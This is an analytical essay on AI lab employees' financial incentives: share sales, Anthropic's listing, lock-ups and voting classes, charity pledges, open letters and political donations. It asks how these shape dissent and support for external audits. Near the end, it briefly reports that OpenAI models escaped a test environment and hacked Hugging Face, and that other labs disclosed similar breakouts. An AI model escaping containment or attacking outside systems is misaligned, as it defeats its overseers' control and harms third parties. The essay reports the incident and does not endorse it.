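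An employee who resigns gives up influence as well as money. She can no longer object to a particular release, refuse to work on it, or tell managers what outside testers ought to look for. The lab also loses someone who worried about risk, and may replace her with someone who does not. Coxon seems to have recognised this, since he urged researchers who remained at the labs to consider whether to "call for different conditions". His own influence now depended on persuading them, the public and politicians. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. But Sanders had already been calling for AI safeguards and regulation.

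People who worry but say nothing are much harder to study than those who speak out. If four former employees criticise a lab in public, another six might share their concerns but keep quiet to protect their shares, or another 96 might, and the public couldn't tell which. OpenAI's agreements made this worse by forbidding people to say why they were silent. Public criticism can also mislead in the other direction, since former employees who think their lab behaves well seldom make headlines by saying so.

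Coxon said he had discussed his decision with "many" colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's course was dangerous. He thought they stayed out of fatalism, having accepted that the race would continue and that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. He did not say that they stayed for their shares, although he thought many more people at OpenAI were there "just for money" or had not considered the stakes.

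His explanation may be right, but he could only know what colleagues chose to tell him. A person with a few million dollars still to vest can sincerely say that her resignation would not stop the race, but she might find that argument less persuasive if she could leave without losing the money.

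## Share sales since 2024 and Anthropic's stock market listing

Coxon gave up shares that had not yet vested. Many of his former colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic already owned theirs and have had several chances to sell them since late 2024. These sales have involved much more money than OpenAI's earlier sale at an $86 billion valuation.

| Date | Seller and amount | Buyer | Valuation | Number of sellers | Cap per person |
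|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI staff, up to $1.6 billion | SoftBank | $157 billion | About 400 eligible | $10 million |
| October 2025 | OpenAI staff, $6.6 billion | Investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank | About $500 billion | More than 600 | $30 million |
| August 2026 | OpenAI staff, reportedly $7 billion | OpenAI | — | — | — |
| 2026, before the listing | Anthropic staff | Investors | Reportedly $350 billion | — | — |

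Goldman reported the SoftBank terms while the offer was still open, so some of the 400 may have kept their shares. The figures for the later sales come from press reports, which give the least information about Anthropic. But *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* confirms that some Anthropic employees sold shares privately to investors before the listing.

About 75 people reportedly sold the full $30 million each in October 2025. Together they would have received $2.25 billion, a third of the total, leaving the others an average of about $8 million each.

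### Whether cash makes dissent easier

An employee who has sold some of her shares risks a smaller share of her wealth if she annoys her employer. Suppose two colleagues each have $2 million in unvested equity. The first also has $200,000 in savings, and the second has $5 million from earlier share sales. If both lost their unvested equity, the first would lose 91% of her wealth and the second 29%. Economists often assume that halving a person's wealth hurts her equally whether she is rich or poor. On that assumption, the loss would hurt the first colleague about seven times as much as the second.

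The price effect is also weaker for the second colleague, because a bad test result cannot reduce the money she already has in the bank. Even after tax, someone who sold $8 million of shares could probably retire, so a threat to her job would not frighten her much.

But cash may lead people to leave quietly instead of speaking up. A worried employee who no longer needs the salary can retire or start her own company. If the people who worry most are the first to go, a share sale could leave fewer critics inside the lab.

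The two resignations in the previous section do not establish whether being able to sell shares makes employees more willing to dissent. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers when most of his family's wealth was at stake, so some people will dissent without cash to fall back on. Most of the hundreds who sold shares in 2025 have not become well-known critics of OpenAI, but they may never have had much to criticise. A useful test would compare people with similar worries about risk who differed only in whether the company had let them sell.

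Employees still waiting to sell have the opposite incentive, and they can easily outnumber the sellers. OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees at the time of the SoftBank offer, but only about 400 people, including some former employees, had held their units long enough to take part. At least four-fifths of the staff therefore had to hope for a later sale. They had reason to avoid news that might put off the next buyer and to stay on good terms with the managers who would set the rules for that sale. Former staff had already learned that such rules could be less generous to them.

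A delay in selling shares can gain or lose employees money, and they cannot know in advance which it will do. OpenAI's valuation more than tripled between the SoftBank sale and the one in October 2025, so anyone who missed the first and sold in the second probably did better. An Anthropic employee who sold at a valuation of $350 billion probably got less than half of what the same shares would have fetched at the listing. But The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply within six months of its 2026 listing, costing staff who had held on to theirs.

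It also matters who buys the shares, because an outside investor who hears about an alarming test result may withdraw or offer less. When a lab buys the shares itself, as OpenAI reportedly did in August 2026, its managers can go ahead despite bad news if they want to keep their staff happy. Test results then have less effect on the sale, but employees depend more on management, which decides the price as well as who may sell.

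Some employees own shares in more than one lab, so a bad test result for one lab might lower the value of their shares in it and raise the value of their shares in another. Goldman pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 to help found Anthropic, seemed to qualify for the SoftBank sale if they still held OpenAI equity. Anthropic declined to comment.

On balance, cash probably makes it easier to resign in protest, because a person with $8 million in the bank needs neither the job nor the next sale. It probably does less to embolden people who want to stay, because they keep receiving new grants that they could lose.

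### A daily price and a timetable for selling

Anthropic's staff no longer depend on the company to find buyers for their shares. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold for about $94 billion.

Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of those shares, worth about $2 billion, and the company sold the rest. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported that Anthropic was working on a plan for such sales and considering longer lock-ups than usual.

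Anthropic's lock-up releases shares in stages. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. EconoTimes reported that a draft of the terms capped these early sales at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. If the 315 million shares are that 10%, the group holds about 3.15 billion shares and rights to shares, worth about $260 billion at the offer price.

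That would average about $50 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,000 current employees. The average is misleading because former staff and outside directors own part of the total, some of the equity has not vested, and people who joined early probably own far more than recent recruits. Still, an employee with even a small fraction of $50 million would have a lot of money tied to one company's share price.

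Further blocks of shares, from staff and other holders, become eligible for sale on fixed dates:

| Date | Shares that may be sold |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion |

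More shares follow over the next year, roughly every two weeks after each set of results, so employees have a series of sale dates to worry about. But the company published this timetable in its prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors, so managers cannot quietly postpone a date over a disagreement with staff, as they could with a tender offer. Once the lock-up ends, an employee who wants to criticise the company can sell her vested shares first, as long as she follows insider trading rules.

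The daily share price lets employees see immediately how investors react to bad news, but it moves so much for other reasons that the effect of a single test would often be hard to see. MarketWatch reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the following day at $88.30, a fall of about a fifth. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

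The engineer in the earlier example expected an outside test to reduce the value of her shares by 0.5%, or $25,000 on a holding worth $5 million at the offer price. That holding would have been worth $6.7 million at the opening and $5.3 million at the end of the next day, a fall of $1.4 million. Her expected loss from the test is very small by comparison, and she might reasonably stop worrying about it. However, people who check a share price every day may also come to care more about what moves it.

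### What Anthropic now has to disclose

A listed company in the United States must have its accounts audited every year, publish results every quarter, and report certain important events soon after they happen. It may not mislead investors about anything that matters to the value of their shares. Anthropic's staff can therefore compare what the company tells investors about risk with what they see at work.

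These duties fall well short of external testing. An auditor who checks Anthropic's accounts does not check whether its models are safe, and securities law contains no general requirement to publish every worrying test result. A company can satisfy much of what the law does require with broad warnings. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

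The law protects employees of listed companies from retaliation if they report suspected securities fraud. An Anthropic engineer who knows that the company has told investors something false about its safeguards is therefore protected if she reports it. The protection does not extend to an engineer who complains only that the company should invite more outside testers, because refusing a voluntary test is not fraud.

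If the engineer learns that an unpublished test has found a serious fault, and the news would probably lower the share price, insider trading law bars her from selling her shares until the result is public. If she needs the money, she has a reason to want the result published, but she would then have to sell at the lower price. Someone who never sees the result can sell freely, so an employee with shares to sell might prefer to avoid the testing altogether.

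OpenAI was still privately held, so it had fewer of these duties. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, said it was hard to tell how well OpenAI was governed because the law required it to publish so little.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate ownership of the company's value from control over its decisions. The table draws on the prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

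| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
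| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share gives them more votes than all other shareholders combined on most shareholder questions. Selling more stock to the public does not dilute that power, and the founders keep the share even if they give away nearly all their other stock. The share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders are left in their joint company for a period of 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so employees who own Class A stock could help decide the outcome.

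Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company to its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust chose one of the company's five directors at first, and that number rose in stages to three. The trust now appoints four of seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three.

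The trust could in principle insist on outside scrutiny by choosing directors who favour it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise the company and replace directors, but they cannot order a test themselves. The founders helped to select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thought this could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

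Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model, but Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, names the committee's two members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's arrangements are clearer on this point because its agreement with California's attorney general lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt a release.

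Outsiders have also found it hard to establish who could remove the trust. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a law paper arguing that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust's control. That October, in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement, which is not public. Fortune and loops were both describing the structure before the listing.

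### What a vote gives employees

Owning ordinary Anthropic shares gives employees almost no formal say over safety. Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote", which also applies to staff who hold it. Like Amazon's employees, they could propose a resolution, perhaps one asking for regular outside tests. KSL reports that the founders' majority covers shareholder proposals generally, so the resolution would fail if the founders opposed it. It might still bring publicity, which may have been all the Amazon campaign achieved.

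Class E shares give employees a separate vote, but Anthropic limits it to a few matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. These appear to be changes to how the company is governed, and nothing suggests that employees could use the vote to demand a test or block a release. Most Class E voters will also own Class A stock or hope to, and they may vote with its price in mind.

Employees might also vote against the trust, which Mowshowitz thinks they and the founders can together overrule. If the trust's directors insisted on an outside test that would delay an important model, and the founders objected, staff might be able to help the founders by voting. They would give up nothing by doing so, whereas OpenAI staff who sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023 had to threaten to leave for jobs at Microsoft. Class E could therefore weaken independent scrutiny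 as easily as protect it.

How employees would use that vote depends on who they are, and Anthropic's workforce has changed. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its culture of caution as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its aim of putting safety first. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters against using AI to build more powerful AI.

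The founders have at least some protection from outside investors who might want less spent on safety, but less protection from one another's mistakes. Because of the trust's power over the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the usual requirements for independent directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominations and governance committee.

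### Staff shares given to charity

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. These pledges would be worth about $110 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at that price, into its Public Benefit Fund. Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that other employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their gifts.

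An employee who plans to give her shares away may care more about their price, and mind losing them more, than a selfish colleague who is already rich. A person's second $10 million improves her own life much less than the first, but a charity that distributes medicine can go on using more money for a long time.

The engineer from the earlier example faced an expected loss of $40,000 for signing a petition that made an accident less likely by one in 100,000. If she valued each life at $10 million, signing was worthwhile if the accident would kill at least 400 people. Now suppose she would have donated the money to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000. Her expected loss would have saved eight lives, so signing is worthwhile only if the accident would kill at least 800,000 people. She should still sign if she fears that AI could kill everyone, but if she fears something on the scale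 of an industrial disaster, she might do more good by staying quiet and keeping her grant.

Once an employee has transferred her vested stock to a charity, she can no longer lose it by dissenting, although she may still want the price to stay high until the charity sells.

Some of this money will probably go to organisations that work on AI safety, because many early Anthropic employees came from the effective altruism movement. A group that campaigns for regulation or tests models could then depend on donations that rise and fall with the share price of a company it is supposed to criticise.

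An outside tester in this position would face the same two effects as its donors. Suppose it holds $10 million of Anthropic stock and publishes a finding that lowers the price by 5%. It loses $500,000, and unlike the engineer, who could barely change the outcome, it caused the whole loss itself. It can avoid this loss by selling donated shares as soon as it receives them, but the second effect would remain, because donors who dislike the report may give nothing next year.

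Testers can reduce that second risk by publishing the names of their donors, or by limiting how much of their budget comes from staff at the labs they test. Receiving the money through a foundation that chooses recipients without consulting its donors would add some distance, provided they do not also run it. The strictest rule is to refuse money from the staff of any lab the organisation tests. This is expensive for a small group, because the people who care enough about AI risk to pay for testing, and can afford to, often work at those labs.

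## Shareholding staff who asked for regulation: letters and donations, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, many lab employees have asked governments to regulate the companies whose shares they own. On 9 September 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly backed California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature had passed in August and Governor Gavin Newsom had not yet signed. They were supporting a measure that would have let outsiders examine their employers, unlike the OpenAI employees who had threatened their board ten months earlier.

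### The letter for SB 1047

Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 and cited San Francisco Standard figures on the signatories who then worked for companies that opposed the bill.

| Status in September 2024 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind employees | 19 |
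| OpenAI employees | 15 |
| Meta employees | 3 |
| Others, including Anthropic staff, former employees and anonymous signers | 76 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, including a procedure for testing whether the model could cause a disaster, such as a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. From January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complied with the law. The state's attorney general could have asked for the auditor's full report.

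An auditor under this bill would have checked whether the company followed its own protocol, which is less than external testing of the model. This is consistent with the signers' view of testing as something companies could do, since they wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for AI companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms.

The signers may also have wanted protection for themselves. The bill would have barred developers from retaliating against employees who reported certain violations or dangers to the attorney general or the state's labour commissioner. This would have reduced the forfeiture effect for an employee who reported a danger, but not for one who only signed a letter.

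OpenAI had opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the United States needed clear federal rules instead (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill.

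The 15 OpenAI employees therefore contradicted their employer only four months after it had dropped its threat to cancel the vested units of employees who left. They also risked annoying the managers who would decide, three months later, who could sell units to SoftBank. But fewer than 1% of the company's staff signed, compared with 97% for the letter supporting Altman.

Anthropic's signers risked less because their company had helped amend the bill and, as Fortune (2024) reported, neither supported nor opposed the final version. Former employees had no job to lose, although some still had shares.

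Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, when smaller models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not object to the audits. But according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from the bill's successor, SB 53, to satisfy its opponents. CIO Dive reports that Newsom did not sign laws on independent AI auditors until 2026. The letter is good evidence that a few shareholding employees would publicly contradict their managers over outside scrutiny, but it did not get them the audits.

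### What *Pacing the Frontier* requested

About ten times as many people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The statement said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems, but competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

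The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that the signers wanted only the option to pause or slow down in case the world needed it, and did not ask anyone to do so yet. They did not say what should trigger a slowdown or who would enforce it.

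The signers did not ask for external testing either. A government could do everything in the statement without requiring any lab to admit an outside tester. The statement may be indirectly connected to testing, because rival labs would be unlikely to take one another's word that they had slowed down, and an agreement to do so would be hard to enforce unless somebody checked. The signers also wanted time to strengthen oversight. But an employee could sign and still oppose an outside test of her own lab's next model.

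According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the organisers required signers to confirm their identity through a company email address or send proof of employment, such as a photograph of a staff badge. The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, which Huxiu broke down by company, and later reached 1,171.

| Company | Signatures | Share of total |
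|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 331 | 29% |
| Google | 192 | 17% |
| Meta | 63 | 6% |
| Others | 15 | 1% |

About 267 of these people withheld their names from the public list, which leaves roughly 867, or three-quarters, who signed by name.

Huxiu estimated that about one in four Anthropic employees had signed. That may be too high, since 533 signers would be about one in nine of the 5,000 employees the company had by November. At OpenAI, 331 signers would be about one in twelve if it still had roughly 4,000 employees, as it did in 2025. Most people at both companies did not sign, though some may have been too busy or not heard about the statement in time.

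### What the signers risked

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI took little risk by signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies then endorsed the statement. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, quotes Altman saying on a podcast that Tuesday that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

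Some people may have signed before they knew that their company would approve, but staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind could guess that their leaders would be sympathetic. Anthropic had argued in June that the world should keep the option of slowing down, and two weeks before the statement appeared, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an international body to oversee AI.

The statement is still useful evidence of what people at the labs believe. More than a thousand verified employees thought their own field might have to slow down, and some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down in order to survive. The signatures cannot show how much money any of these people would give up for a slowdown.

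The anonymous signers complicate this a little. They may have feared their managers' reaction or just disliked publicity. It would help to know how many worked at Google or Meta, which had not endorsed the statement, but Huxiu doesn't break them down by company.

Meta's 63 signers took more of a risk. On the day the statement appeared, their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against that way of thinking in the Wall Street Journal. According to Huxiu, he thought it was dangerous in itself to believe that AI could be safe only if a few people held extreme power over it. Yet Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement and commented that AI was advancing at a rate "our society might not be ready for".

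Zhao and his colleagues may not have known about the article when they signed. Zhao also took unusually little risk by dissenting, because Meta had paid a great deal to hire him from OpenAI and would have struggled to replace him. Meta's managers also could not have stopped him from selling his vested stock. A junior engineer at Meta with most of her grant still unvested had more to fear, so her signature would be stronger evidence of her convictions.

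### How regulation can raise a lab's share price

Some critics thought the signers were protecting their companies. Huxiu cites a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who noted that Kimi K3, an open model, had just topped the rankings. The commenter asked whether the leading labs wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose. A think-tank scholar said that companies could slow themselves down but should not ask the government to limit the whole industry.

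A coalition opposing SB 1047 had raised a related objection in a letter published by the R Street Institute, arguing that the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. Companies that charge for access to private models would then have fewer free competitors.

A rule can help a lab's shareholders even if nobody designed it to hurt rivals. In the earlier example, the voluntary outside test had a 20% chance of reducing the value of the engineer's company by 5%, so she expected to lose $50,000 on her $5 million of shares.

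Suppose four of those five percentage points come from customers who switch to a rival while the company fixes its model. If a law makes every lab take the same test, the company will lose customers when its own model does badly but gain some when a rival's does. If the rivals are similar, these roughly cancel out. That leaves a 20% chance of losing one point, an expected loss of 0.2%. Since the test saves an expected 0.5% by making accidents less likely, the engineer now expects to gain 0.3%, or $15,000. If the law also drove out free competitors and thereby added 2% to the company's value, she would gain $115,000.

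An employee can therefore oppose a voluntary test and support a law requiring all labs to take the same test, solely to protect the value of her shares. Her support for the law would be weak evidence that she would accept a test that only her own company had to take.

But the same calculation weakens the critics' argument. People who sincerely want a slowdown have as much reason as a self-interested shareholder to insist that it cover every lab, because customers and investors might otherwise move to a less careful one. The signers themselves gave this reason.

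It is also unclear whether limits on frontier models would favour the leading labs. If a leading lab has to wait before building a more capable model, trailing labs may catch up. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, which suggests that they expected it to hurt them more than their competitors, although companies can misjudge their interests. But if the limits also applied to trailing labs, they could preserve the leaders' advantage for years.

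*Pacing the Frontier* left important details open, and companies will try to influence them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that AI companies now see some regulation as inevitable and concentrate on making the rules as favourable to themselves as possible. An employee who signed for honest reasons could end up helping her employer get a rule that mainly protects its market share.

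### Political donations by OpenAI's staff and its president

In 2026, some OpenAI employees spent their own money on politicians who wanted stricter rules, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were among the main funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour the AI industry. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give money directly to candidates.

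| Donors | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting President Trump | $25 million |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC for stricter AI rules | More than $215,000 |
| One OpenAI employee | Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Alex Bores | $200,000 |
| Donors who named OpenAI as their employer | Campaigns of Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel | About $220,000 |

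*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) gives the staff figures, and Attack of the Fanboy reports the MAGA Inc. gift, citing WIRED. The three staff amounts total about $635,000, and the Brockmans gave almost 40 times as much to Leading the Future alone.

One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, donated at least $428,000, two-thirds of the staff total. He gave $200,000 each to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC and the rest to the three candidates. He told WIRED that his four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

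Most of the other gifts were much smaller. In Transformer's list of donations from June, many OpenAI employees had given $7,000 to Bores, Wiener or both. Leo Gao, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, gave $7,000 to each. (The list also includes Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic by 2025, so the totals may count some former staff.)

Both recipients had worked to put AI labs under outside scrutiny. Wiener wrote SB 1047, and Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers meet safety and reporting requirements. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores in his primary for Congress. Groups that wanted stricter rules spent more than $19 million supporting him, but he narrowly lost in June.

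According to Gizmodo, Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, supported an Illinois AI bill in May 2026 but criticised its requirement for third-party audits, warning that the audits could become politicised or ineffective. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given money to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future denies opposing all regulation and says it supports federal rules.

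Anthropic's employees had less reason to defy their executives, since both backed the same side (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*). The OpenAI employees who donated were in effect supporting the politics of their employer's main rival, so their gifts are harder to explain as loyalty to the company or concern for its share price.

### Brockman's cancelled gift

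The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million in all. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PAC expected the second half by the end of March 2026 but did not receive it. In June, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible that the group had become such a distraction for people at OpenAI. The message became public on 30 September, when the New York Times published it.

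At a meeting in May, employees pressed OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, about the company's relationship with Leading the Future. On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that Brockman's support for the group was personal and that all employees were free to make their own donations. Brockman wrote to staff ten days later. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited employees with the reversal. Guardrails Alliance, a rival campaign with an interest in claiming victory, credited pressure from both inside and outside the company.

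Brockman apologised to staff in his message, which supports the view that they influenced him. But the money was already late before the May meeting, so he may have been having doubts for other reasons. Voters were also turning against AI and data centres. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes any association with the group as almost poisonous to candidates by the autumn. The staff gifts to Guardrails Alliance probably had little effect on him, because WIRED did not report them until July, a month after his message.

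Even if employees deserve most of the credit, they only persuaded one executive to stop spending his own money. That was a real concession, but it cost OpenAI nothing and may have spared it some bad publicity. Leading the Future still had the first $25 million and another $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### Why a donation can reveal more than a signature

An employee gives up almost nothing by signing a statement that her employer endorses, so someone who is mildly worried may sign as readily as someone who is terrified. A donor has to decide how much money to give, and the amount can reflect how worried she is. US campaign filings generally publish larger donors' names and employers, so her managers can find out which side she supported.

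A large political donation from an ordinary employee is also hard to explain as an investment. In the example above, a testing law would raise the value of the engineer's shares by $15,000, or by $115,000 if it also drove out competitors. If she gave $428,000, she would lose at least $313,000, even if her donation alone decided whether the law passed. She must want the law for some other reason, such as its effect on safety.

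A political donation can be profitable, however, for someone with a very large holding. Suppose a founder owns $10 billion of shares and expects a new law to lower their value by 5%, or $500 million. A gift of $25 million to the law's opponents would pay for itself if it made the law more than five percentage points less likely to pass. This doesn't show that Brockman gave for financial reasons, and he has said that his donations serve OpenAI's mission. But because a founder's gift can make sense as an investment, it is weaker evidence of his convictions than a researcher's smaller gift is of hers.

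Donations have their own weaknesses as evidence. A donor may like a candidate for reasons unrelated to AI, and seven people at a company of thousands may not resemble their colleagues. The amounts depend on wealth as well as conviction. A gift of $7,000 was less than half a percent of OpenAI's average stock award for 2025. An employee who has sold millions of dollars of shares can give $200,000 far more easily than a new colleague whose stock has not vested, even if the new colleague is more worried.

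## OpenAI's and Anthropic's acceptance of outside auditors in 2026, and the part staff played

Employees can show what they want through letters and donations, but outside testers get into a lab only if its managers agree or a law requires it. In the second half of 2026, managers at both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let them in, and OpenAI also endorsed audit laws of a kind it had fought two years earlier. Staff at both companies were speaking out unusually often in those months, so if employee pressure can produce external testing, its effects should be visible in this period.

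The table lists the main events, along with anything similar that staff had publicly requested beforehand.

| Date | Event | Earlier public request by staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI opposes SB 53, California's AI transparency law | 15 OpenAI employees had backed its stricter predecessor, SB 1047 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models hack Hugging Face during a test | — |
| 21 August 2026 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | None known for these changes |
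| By 12 September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI, promises to admit embedded evaluators | None known |
| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI backs parts of a federal audit bill | The SB 1047 letter had supported audits under state law |
| By 2 October 2026 | OpenAI backs a California audit bill | The SB 1047 letter, as above |
| 15 October 2026 | Anthropic announces access for six METR staff | None known |
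| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI announces four embedded assessors | Three dismissed researchers had asked OpenAI to keep its promise |

Employees may also have made requests in private, so the last column probably understates what they asked for.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's new position on audit laws

During internal testing at OpenAI in July 2026, two models escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no disclosure rule then in force covered the incident, so OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts a few days later.

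On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This closely matches what had happened at Hugging Face, so the incident is enough to explain the request without any pressure from staff. The changes Constantin lists also concern monitoring and security, not outside auditors.

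Three weeks later, on 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers in Washington that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan federal bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had never before supported a federal requirement of this kind. The company had argued against SB 1047 partly by saying that the rules should be federal, so its support for audits was more of a reversal than its support for a federal bill.

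The FRONTIER Act was before Congress when Lehane spoke. Anthropic's own draft bill leaked in the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the draft better. He also pointed out that Anthropic had helped to get SB 53 passed and had argued for a stronger version.

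By early October, OpenAI had also backed two state bills, which Curi describes as a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Curi doesn't give the outcome of the Illinois bill. OpenAI supported the California bill "at the 11th hour", according to Curi, and it was probably among the laws on independent AI auditors that Governor Newsom signed in 2026. Such late support is hard to interpret, because a company may endorse a bill it dislikes once it expects the bill to pass.

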